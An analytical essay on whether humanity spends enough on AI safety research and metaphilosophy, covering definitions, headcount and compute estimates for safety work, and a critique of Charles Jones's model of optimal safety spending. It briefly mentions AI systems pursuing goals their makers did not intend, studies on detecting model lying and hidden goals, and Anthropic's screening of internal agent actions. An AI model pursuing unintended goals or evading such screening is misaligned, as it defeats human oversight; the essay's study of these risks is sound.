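# Can humanity be careful enough about transformative AI when it invests so little in safety research and metaphilosophy?

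## What "careful enough" means

Companies and governments are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that grow more capable each year. Some researchers expect later systems to change the world as deeply as industrialization did, and some fear they could end human civilization or permanently cripple it. AI safety research is the effort to prevent such harm. Metaphilosophy, a much smaller field, is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning succeed or fail. Societies put far less money and talent into both fields than into building AI, and people who study the risks disagree about whether humanity can be careful enough despite this.

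Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long written about AI safety and metaphilosophy, and has shaped much of the philosophical side of this question. He once described what he would expect in a parallel universe with a saner civilization. Many philosophy professors there would work with AI researchers to improve the philosophical reasoning of AI systems. They might go on television and quote the Chinese saying about feeding an army for a thousand days to use it for an hour. Sponsors would have funded huge prizes to attract promising ideas from outsiders, and staff to filter out the bad ones. There might be long public debates about whether to pause or slow AI development until research on metaphilosophy caught up.

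Dai sees little of this happening. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) wondered why almost nobody else was interested in the subject, even as other areas of AI safety attracted more money and talent. There is some interest, though. In *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the research group AI Impacts counted 90 entries to a prize contest on roughly this topic. The sketch also gives no argument for what it describes. Someone could agree that the professors and the prizes are missing and still think that a sane civilization would do without them, because the problem isn't real, or it can wait, or AI itself will solve it.

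### The terms

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. One example is AI that could do all the work of human scientists, and thereby invent the technology behind such a change. Another is AI that could do, unaided and for about the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Surveillance technology or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they caused a large enough change. The AI need not be conscious or match people at everything. The term is meant to be broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a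 human can.

Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. To correct this, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than any that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually concerns something far smaller. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is far from obvious what it would mean for particular advances in AI to set off change on that scale. This vagueness matters little in a general discussion of risk, but it would matter a great deal for a rule such as "no transformative AI before the safety checks are complete", because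 somebody would have to say which system the rule covers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the standard definition and deliberately made it wider than extinction. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise includes three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a dystopia from which there is no way out, such as a dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its own overthrow permanently impossible. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out at some point, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction must come early to count as an existential catastrophe.

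Bostrom illustrates what is special about such losses with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the lesser war could carry on a history that may last another billion years. Societies usually become careful by suffering an accident, limiting the damage and changing the rules. Whether or not Parfit's ranking is right, nobody would be in a position to do that after an existential catastrophe, so the precautions have to be good enough the first time.

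People disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this criterion, work on algorithmic bias or privacy counts as much as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to mean only preventing catastrophes from future systems, or to mean a branch of safety engineering. For the question of whether humanity can survive transformative AI, a definition between these broad and narrow ones fits best. It covers technical and governance work meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. One example is research on "debate", in which one AI system defends an answer against another's challenges so that a human who could not have checked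 the answer unaided can judge which side won.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they face a confusing question and have no established method for answering it. For example, whether insects deserve moral concern is a philosophical question. A metaphilosophical question is whether centuries of disagreement about ethics show that ethical questions have no answers, or only that philosophers have been using poor methods. Dai would consider metaphilosophy solved once people understood the practice of philosophy at least as well as they now understand the practice of mathematics or science.

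Dai thinks such an understanding would be useful because philosophy, though slow, has sometimes produced a faster method for a whole class of questions. Thinkers worked out how to do science, for example, instead of settling questions about nature one at a time by philosophical argument. He hopes for something similar with philosophy itself. He is interested in AI because he worries that a powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, could act on mistaken philosophical ideas on an enormous scale. Avoiding that would take philosophical competence, the ability of a person, a society or an AI to make real progress on questions that have no agreed method.

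### Why the care has to be collective

For some dangers, one careful party can protect everyone. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defense for the whole planet on its own. With dangerous technology, every party often has to be careful. Suppose that four of five leading AI developers test their systems thoroughly and the fifth does not. If the fifth developer's system can cause a catastrophe, the other four developers' testing does not protect anyone from it. Bostrom thinks that giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join, because "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration".

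His "may" is important because careful developers could publish safety methods that a careless rival could easily adopt, or use their own systems to detect and contain the damage that a rival's system does. How far one careless actor can undo everyone else's work therefore depends on how quickly harm spreads and how well others can defend against it, and both are open questions for transformative AI. Whatever the answers, how careful the best developer is remains a poor guide to how careful humanity is as a whole. Humanity could achieve collective care without a world government, through law, treaties or a common professional practice, provided that these reach the actors who matter.

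Safety from existential risk is also a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A country that makes the world safer gets only a small part of the benefit, and people not yet born, who stand to gain the most, cannot pay for any of it.

### Amount, coverage and restraint

There is no accepted standard for how careful a civilization should be. Dai's sketch combines three things that can exist separately: large-scale resources, attention to a problem that others neglect, and a willingness to wait. Each suggests a test of "enough", which can be called amount, coverage and restraint respectively, though this division is provisional.

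A society passes the test of amount when another dollar for safety, spent the way such dollars usually are, would do no more good than in its best other use. If a catastrophe would do the equivalent of L dollars of damage, and a dollar spent elsewhere brings a dollar's worth of benefit, then another dollar on safety is worth spending when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1/L. For a loss of a trillion dollars, the threshold is one in a trillion. Whether a budget of any size is enough therefore depends on how large the loss would be and whether useful projects still need money.

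Nobody can measure these quantities directly, and a reassuring estimate deserves some suspicion. Bostrom observes that when an analysis puts the chance of disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may be much higher. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility of such a flaw. This is a reason not to stop spending because of one low estimate, though it doesn't establish how much to spend.

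A society meets the coverage standard if every important problem has someone competent working on it. Bostrom feared that new money for research on existential risk would go mostly to relatively minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods, while machine superintelligence and other awkward subjects would be underfunded. Dai compares the way AI companies handle ethics and related fields to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists, a gap that hiring more engineers would not fill. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he calls the hardest cases "illegible problems", meaning crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed.

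This test is hard to apply because people have to agree on which problems are important, or at least which are real. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* told Dai that the concept was so broad that thinking hard enough about anything leads to it, and that there may be no correct way of doing philosophy to discover. He added that, with little time left, government regulation and AI safety were more urgent. If he is right about the concept, having nobody work on it is not a failure of coverage. Dai grants that there may be no correct metaphilosophy and wishes more people would study that possibility. His reply has some force, since deciding that a problem can safely be left unstudied also takes somebody's time.

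A society passes the test of restraint if developers hold back dangerous steps until someone has checked them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in timing such restraint, because policy-makers who act early risk acting on a mistake and those who wait for proof risk acting too late. Bostrom wants precautions in place before the first disaster, but he warns that imperfect institutions can do harm by attempting this, since governments could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies. He also counts permanently giving up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, and compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which does not become safe by burning just enough fuel to hover.

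With philosophical questions, it is also hard to know when a check is complete. Dai likens philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer any number of times. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can never tell whether the current one is final. This makes it hard to turn "wait until metaphilosophy catches up" into a rule. Waiting could still be valuable. Dai thinks settling disputes about values probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, and a pause in AI development could partly make up for low investment in the field by giving the few people working on it more years to find one.

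A dam project can pass one of these tests and fail another. A rich town might hire so many engineers to inspect the concrete that spending more on inspections would achieve nothing, while nobody checks whether the valley lies on an earthquake fault. That town passes on amount but fails on coverage. If it then hires a geologist but fills the reservoir before her report arrives, it has fixed its coverage but failed on restraint. A poorer town that employs one engineer and one geologist, and gives each the power to stop the work, might do better on a fraction of the budget.

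Low spending on AI safety therefore does not show by itself that humanity is being careless, because some decisive checks are cheap. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, as Bostrom recounts, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether the explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Such a study costs very little compared with a bomb program, and its value depended on whether the physics was sound and whether a bad answer would have stopped the test. Spending is still evidence of how careful humanity is being, since people who do safety work need salaries and a field with very little money will probably leave some problems untouched. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the spending total includes. A total that covers research on bias and privacy will be larger than one limited to catastrophic harm, even if protection against catastrophe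 is the same.

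## How much is spent on AI safety, and against what

Judging whether humanity spends enough on AI safety requires knowing roughly how much it spends, which is hard to find out. AI companies disclose their revenue and sometimes their computing bills, but they rarely say what share of their effort goes to safety. Outsiders have therefore counted what they can see, mostly names on staff pages and titles on research blogs. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also released a figure for its own computing power. Each of these sources defines safety work differently, so readers need to know what each one includes before comparing it with spending on AI as a whole.

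### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people who each work half-time on safety count as one full-time equivalent.) McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents to 1,100 in three years.

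McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and research, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" at how many people worked on AI safety there. For AI companies, he used their research agendas and outputs, and tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability (research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer). He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

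A government body has the largest staff on each of his two lists. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, leads the technical list with 50 people and has another 25 in governance. The European AI Office leads the non-technical list, also with 50. He put the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK institute's American counterpart, at only 10.

Some of the apparent growth since 2022 is probably due to McAleese's earlier count missing organizations that already existed. Adding up his 2025 staff figures for the technical organizations that were active in 2022 gives about 390 people, instead of the 300 he counted then. Growth from 390 to his 2025 total of 604 is a little over 55%, whereas his two headline figures suggest a doubling. The actual growth was probably somewhere in between, because the 390 may include staff hired after 2022.

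Several readers thought the 2025 total was too low. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese granted that his method would miss employees who work on safety only some of the time, and that a company could have many of them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list has 10. He added that many Chinese groups were missing and that many academics do safety work without belonging to a self-described safety organization.

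Another reader argued on statistical grounds that the current count is probably too low. McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, for example from fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing people now too, perhaps so many that the true number is 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that he had also changed his model. The old model assumed that an organization starts with one person and grows steadily, while the new one uses its current staff size for every year since it began. This weakens the argument a good deal, because an increase caused by the new model is not evidence that people are missing from the current count. The specific omissions that readers pointed out are better evidence of an undercount.

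The estimate also overcounts in places. McAleese assigned 25 people to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on transformative AI. The rest covers AI ethics and the humanities more broadly. Other general-purpose institutes on the non-technical list may be overcounted in the same way, so the non-technical figure of 500 is less reliable than the technical figure of 600.

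For the test of coverage, how these people are spread across subjects matters more than how many there are. McAleese placed each organization in a single category. The organizations under interpretability have about 120 people in total, and those still active in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, have 8. The categories are crude (all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers), and there is none for metaphilosophy. Even so, some subjects in this field of 600 people evidently depend on a handful of researchers.

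Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, asked the large AI companies how many people they employ on safety, and they declined to say. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to the full column, which ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for her. It identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees.

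Six months earlier, McAleese had found about 105 people at the same companies, counting both technical and governance staff (xAI is not on his list). Hiring could explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff. Glass.ai included people who protect AI products from attackers and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also included bug bounty participants, who get paid for finding flaws, and fellows on temporary contracts. Many of these people would count as safety staff to someone worried about AI products in general, but not to someone worried about human extinction.

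OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 materially understated the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the companies gave a better figure, although only they could correct the estimates. Glass.ai's estimates may still be too low, because people who do safety work under a generic job title are easy to miss in public data.

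Replacing McAleese's figures for these companies with Glass.ai's raises the world total from about 1,100 to about 1,370. Doubling his original total, in line with the most generous view of what he missed, gives 2,200. The evidence therefore suggests a total of roughly one to two thousand people, though a strict definition of safety would put the number near the bottom of that range or below it.

### Publications

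Companies' publications also indicate what they work on. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023. He used one of Google's Gemini language models to assign each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities (making AI able to do more) or something else. He then counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded to one and as non-safety if it rounded to zero, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

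The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who called it very robust. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are too incomplete to support that conclusion. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results on a separate website that Finke did not search. A reader used Claude to compile a list of fifteen posts that appear only there, including studies on detecting lying and auditing a model for hidden goals. Adding fifteen safety posts to a sample of 86 could change the trend noticeably. Finke himself suggested that Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while the people who build its products became more vocal.

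The three companies are also hard to compare. Getting a paper into an index is much easier than getting a post onto a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. All three keep private most of the research that makes their best models more capable, but share safety results more freely. This raises the safety share of published work by an amount that only the companies could work out. Finke thought the biggest fault of his analysis was that it counts every title as the same amount of work, when one might represent a week and another a year.

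The trend within a single company is therefore somewhat more informative than the ranking, provided the company hasn't changed what it publishes or where. It is unclear whether Anthropic meets this condition.

### Money and computing power

Computing power (compute) is Anthropic's largest expense, so its allocation is a better guide to where the money goes than titles are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety research when it set up a team that it dissolved within a year.

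Anthropic called its figure conservative because it classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. News outlets have interpreted a second figure, 12%, differently. According to Soni, it is the safety share of research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-driven research used. Both give the same 6% for safety overall.

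The percentage covers only one week, so a single large training run could raise or lower it considerably, and Anthropic did the classifying itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute; theoretical work, for example, uses almost no compute.

With these reservations, we can convert the percentage into dollars. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, and most of the rest to paying customers. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for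 the half-year, or roughly $700 million a year. This may be somewhat too high, because "internal use" includes employees running Claude for ordinary office work.

Headcount gives a rough estimate of what everyone else spends. If each of the 1,100 people on McAleese's lists costs between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, including an office and support staff, the total is $220 million to $550 million a year. The per-person range is only an assumption, and senior researchers at AI companies surely cost more. Much of what philanthropic funders and government institutes spend on AI safety pays these salaries, so adding their budgets to the total would count a lot of the money twice.

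So Anthropic's safety compute alone may cost more than the salaries of everyone McAleese counted. This assumes that we accept Anthropic's own view of what safety work is and that a week in July was typical. If it is roughly right, an estimate of world spending on AI safety based on grants and salaries could miss more than half the money. One or two billion dollars a year for the whole field would be consistent with all this evidence, but that is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because the other companies' safety compute could be large or close to nothing.

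Spending on AI as a whole is far easier to see. The hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centers, will put nearly $700 billion into capital spending in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as buildings and chips, and some of this capacity will not come into use until later years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, its *The finances of AI* showed Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to spend more on capital in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

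The companies that develop the most advanced models spend less than this, though their spending is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's has been tripling. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, of which about half falls due by 2030. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, with the warning that some agreements are conditional and the final bill could be lower.

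Adding the companies' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count some of the same money twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon or Google, the rent helps pay for equipment already included in those firms' capital budgets.

### How the denominator changes the answer

Safety spending as a share of AI spending depends on which total counts as AI spending, and several are reasonable. The percentages below come from dividing the figures already introduced.

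| Safety effort | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute, about $0.36 billion in half a year | Its compute for training, research and internal use, $5.93 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic's safety compute, about $0.36 billion in half a year | All its compute and infrastructure, $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Anthropic's safety compute, about $0.36 billion in half a year | Half of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending, $350 billion | 0.1% |
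| Safety staff at four companies, 373 | All their employees, more than 11,000 | 3.4% at most |
| Assumed cost of 1,100 safety staff, $0.22–0.55 billion a year | The hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending, $700 billion | 0.03–0.08% |

All three Anthropic rows use the same dollar amount for safety compute. That amount is 6% of the company's research compute but 0.1% of the hyperscalers' capital spending, a roughly sixtyfold difference. Both percentages are calculated correctly, so a writer can quote the first to argue that the industry takes safety seriously or the second to argue that it doesn't.

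Research compute is the right denominator for asking how a company divides its efforts between making AI safer and making it more capable, because chips used for one can't be used for the other at the same time. Anthropic's 6% may not be typical of the industry, since the company has built its reputation on safety and chose to publish the number. A company with a much lower share would have less reason to publish it.

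Capital spending is a better measure of society's total investment in AI, but it makes the neglect of safety look worse than it is. The hyperscalers' data centers also run ordinary websites and advertising systems. Even most of the chips meant for AI probably do not serve the developers of the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's estimates of the shares used by the five best-resourced developers. A data center that recommends videos needs some safety work, but proportionally much less than one that trains a system able to do scientific research. The ratio of safety spending to capital spending can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the hyperscalers halved their building plans next year, the ratio would double even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

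Headcounts have different flaws. The 11,000 employees in Olson's comparison include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of safety staff among researchers and engineers must be higher than 3.4%, possibly much higher. A headcount also counts a newly hired fellow the same as a scientist who directs thousands of chips.

Growth rates may be more useful than any of these levels, because errors in a definition matter less if the definition stays the same. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21% a year. One reader compared this with data on capabilities researchers and estimated that their numbers were growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the field. The contrast with compute is far greater. If Anthropic's compute bill quadrupled again in each of the next two years, it would be sixteen times its present size, while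 two years of 21% growth would increase the number of technical safety researchers by less than half.

But this comparison is weaker now that AI systems do part of the research. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If agents like these also take over much of safety research, whether or not anyone should trust them with it, the number of human researchers will become a poor measure of how much gets done, and the share of compute will matter more.

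### What the ratios leave out

Spending is a poor measure of results. Olson notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. She offers both facts as signs that companies commit little to backing up their grand claims, but they could equally show that a small team can achieve a great deal on the right problem.

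McAleese made a similar point when a reader compared his total with the far larger number of people working on climate change. He replied that one could choose comparisons ranging from Isaac Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone, to the Apollo program, which involved about 400,000 people. He thought the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, was a closer match, and that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. His figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT. Another reader answered that undershooting the number of people needed would be much worse than overshooting it, which is true if the stakes are as high as many in the field believe. The ratios don't show how much spending the risk would justify.

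A good deal of safety work also takes place inside ordinary engineering. A car maker that improves its brakes may book the cost under vehicle design, but it has still spent money on safety. Anthropic screens every action of its internal AI agents before they carry it out, and in August 2026 its system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. An accountant could reasonably count that screening as a safety expense or as part of the cost of running agents. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies has no separate category for safety, only research compute, other compute, staff and everything else.

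Anthropic's claim that safety is part of every team's work could be true, but it is also convenient, because outsiders cannot test it. A company could support such a claim by naming the teams and describing what they changed in a model before its release. That would be more persuasive than a larger safety headcount.

Safety spending is even harder to count when the same work improves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it easier to sell. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for pure safety work and another 20% for work that helps both aims equally. It would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, while a rival that did the same research but counted the shared work as safety would report 26%. Anthropic's rule has the merit of being strict, but no way of labeling the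 compute can show whether the shared work reduces the danger by more than the added capability increases it, which is what matters in the end.

Some precautions don't appear as spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the company's prospectus. Such a delay can lose a company a great deal in sales and bears directly on the test of restraint, but it adds nobody to the safety staff and may even reduce the compute bill.

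The label "safety" has become valuable. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed less than six weeks after it published the 6% figure, Anthropic tells investors that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. There is nothing improper about this, and a company that really is careful would want investors to know it. But once customers, investors or regulators start to rank companies by their share of safety spending, every company has a reason to relabel existing work as safety, such as spam filtering or customer support for upset users. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish similar measurements, but Business Today notes that the industry has no standard method for making them. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. They would be most useful if they could see which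 projects the company had labeled as safety work, and not just the total.

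## How much spending the risk would justify

The amount worth spending on AI safety depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do, and how much spending can reduce that likelihood. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) put numbers on all three and concluded that the United States could usually justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

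Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans stayed home and cut back on other activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Jones treats this loss as the price paid to reduce a risk of death. Many experts believe that advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so he suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

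Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two co-authors had calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of them. The 0.3% who died also don't measure what the 4% achieved, because the benefit of the response was the deaths it prevented. People also knew that staying at home made them less likely to catch the virus or pass it on, whereas there is no equally dependable precaution against an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

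Jones therefore uses the pandemic mainly to introduce a method of pricing the risk from AI the way governments price other risks of death. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of death slightly, often by 1 in 10,000, or by inferring it from behavior, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

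At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of GDP (about $85,000). But the $100,000 is a one-time payment, while GDP is a yearly figure. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the payment spread over that time comes to somewhere between 5 and 10% of income a year. Removing the whole risk would be worth that much, and a program that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. The estimate also involves some extrapolation, since a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger.

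### Jones's model

The model has one decision-maker, a typical American who cares only about their own life. For several years they divide their income between consumption and safety. They then face a one-time risk of extinction, which is smaller the more they have spent on safety. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their life.

At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety gains exactly as much as it loses. The loss is whatever the dollar would have bought. The gain is the resulting fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Writing s for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges this balance into a short formula:

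s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. In a cautious example, Jones assumes a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, so raising the safety budget by 1% removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8% of GDP.

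The formula does not give a budget directly, because spending also changes the right-hand side. As the budget grows, less risk remains and another dollar usually achieves less. Jones therefore needs a curve that links every level of spending, x, to a level of risk, δ(x):

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1% in his baseline. φ is the share of this risk that money could remove, which he sets at one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. N is the number of people who contribute, and α controls how quickly the removable risk shrinks as they spend more. Nobody has an intuition about α, so Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, which he also puts at one half. T is the number of years before the danger arrives, which is ten in the baseline.

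With these values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. The table shows how this budget changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
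| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget as well as raise it, because a society that gets most of the available safety cheaply has less reason to keep spending. The last row adds a future population the size of the present one, and Jones counts each future life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. People who worry about extinction usually have a far larger future population in mind, but even this one nearly doubles the budget.

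Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including the initial risk (0 to 2%) and the share of it that could be removed (0 to 100%). The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so a small budget between those levels was best in fewer than 2% of runs. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1% isn't the probability that a large budget is right. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

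### When the best budget is zero

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating the removable risk, measured in years of income. In ten years, the baseline 40-year-old will have a remaining life worth about 120 years of today's consumption, after discounting. Money can remove a 0.5% risk of losing it, so willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's income. If T is ten and ξ, the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, is one half, the product of ξ, T and willingness to pay is 3, and spending is worthwhile. If ξ were only a tenth, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

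Jones did not measure ξ, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The size of his budget therefore depends heavily on a guess about what safety spending achieves.

The March 2025 draft, the source of these results, also seems to mishandle time by counting the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' consumption, or $88,000 per person, and lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the spending isn't justified by Jones's own method. Counting the cost of all ten years removes T from the condition and lowers the baseline product from 3 to 0.3. The best budget would then be zero on Jones's baseline assumptions and in well over a third of the simulations. The same correction lowers the cautious example from 1.8% to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion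 a year. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the 1% conclusion.

If removing half of the removable risk would take about $31 trillion, as the baseline assumes, even the first dollar of spending isn't justified. That doesn't mean society should spend nothing, because early dollars may well do more than the baseline assumes. A field usually has some cheap and promising projects that nobody has paid for yet.

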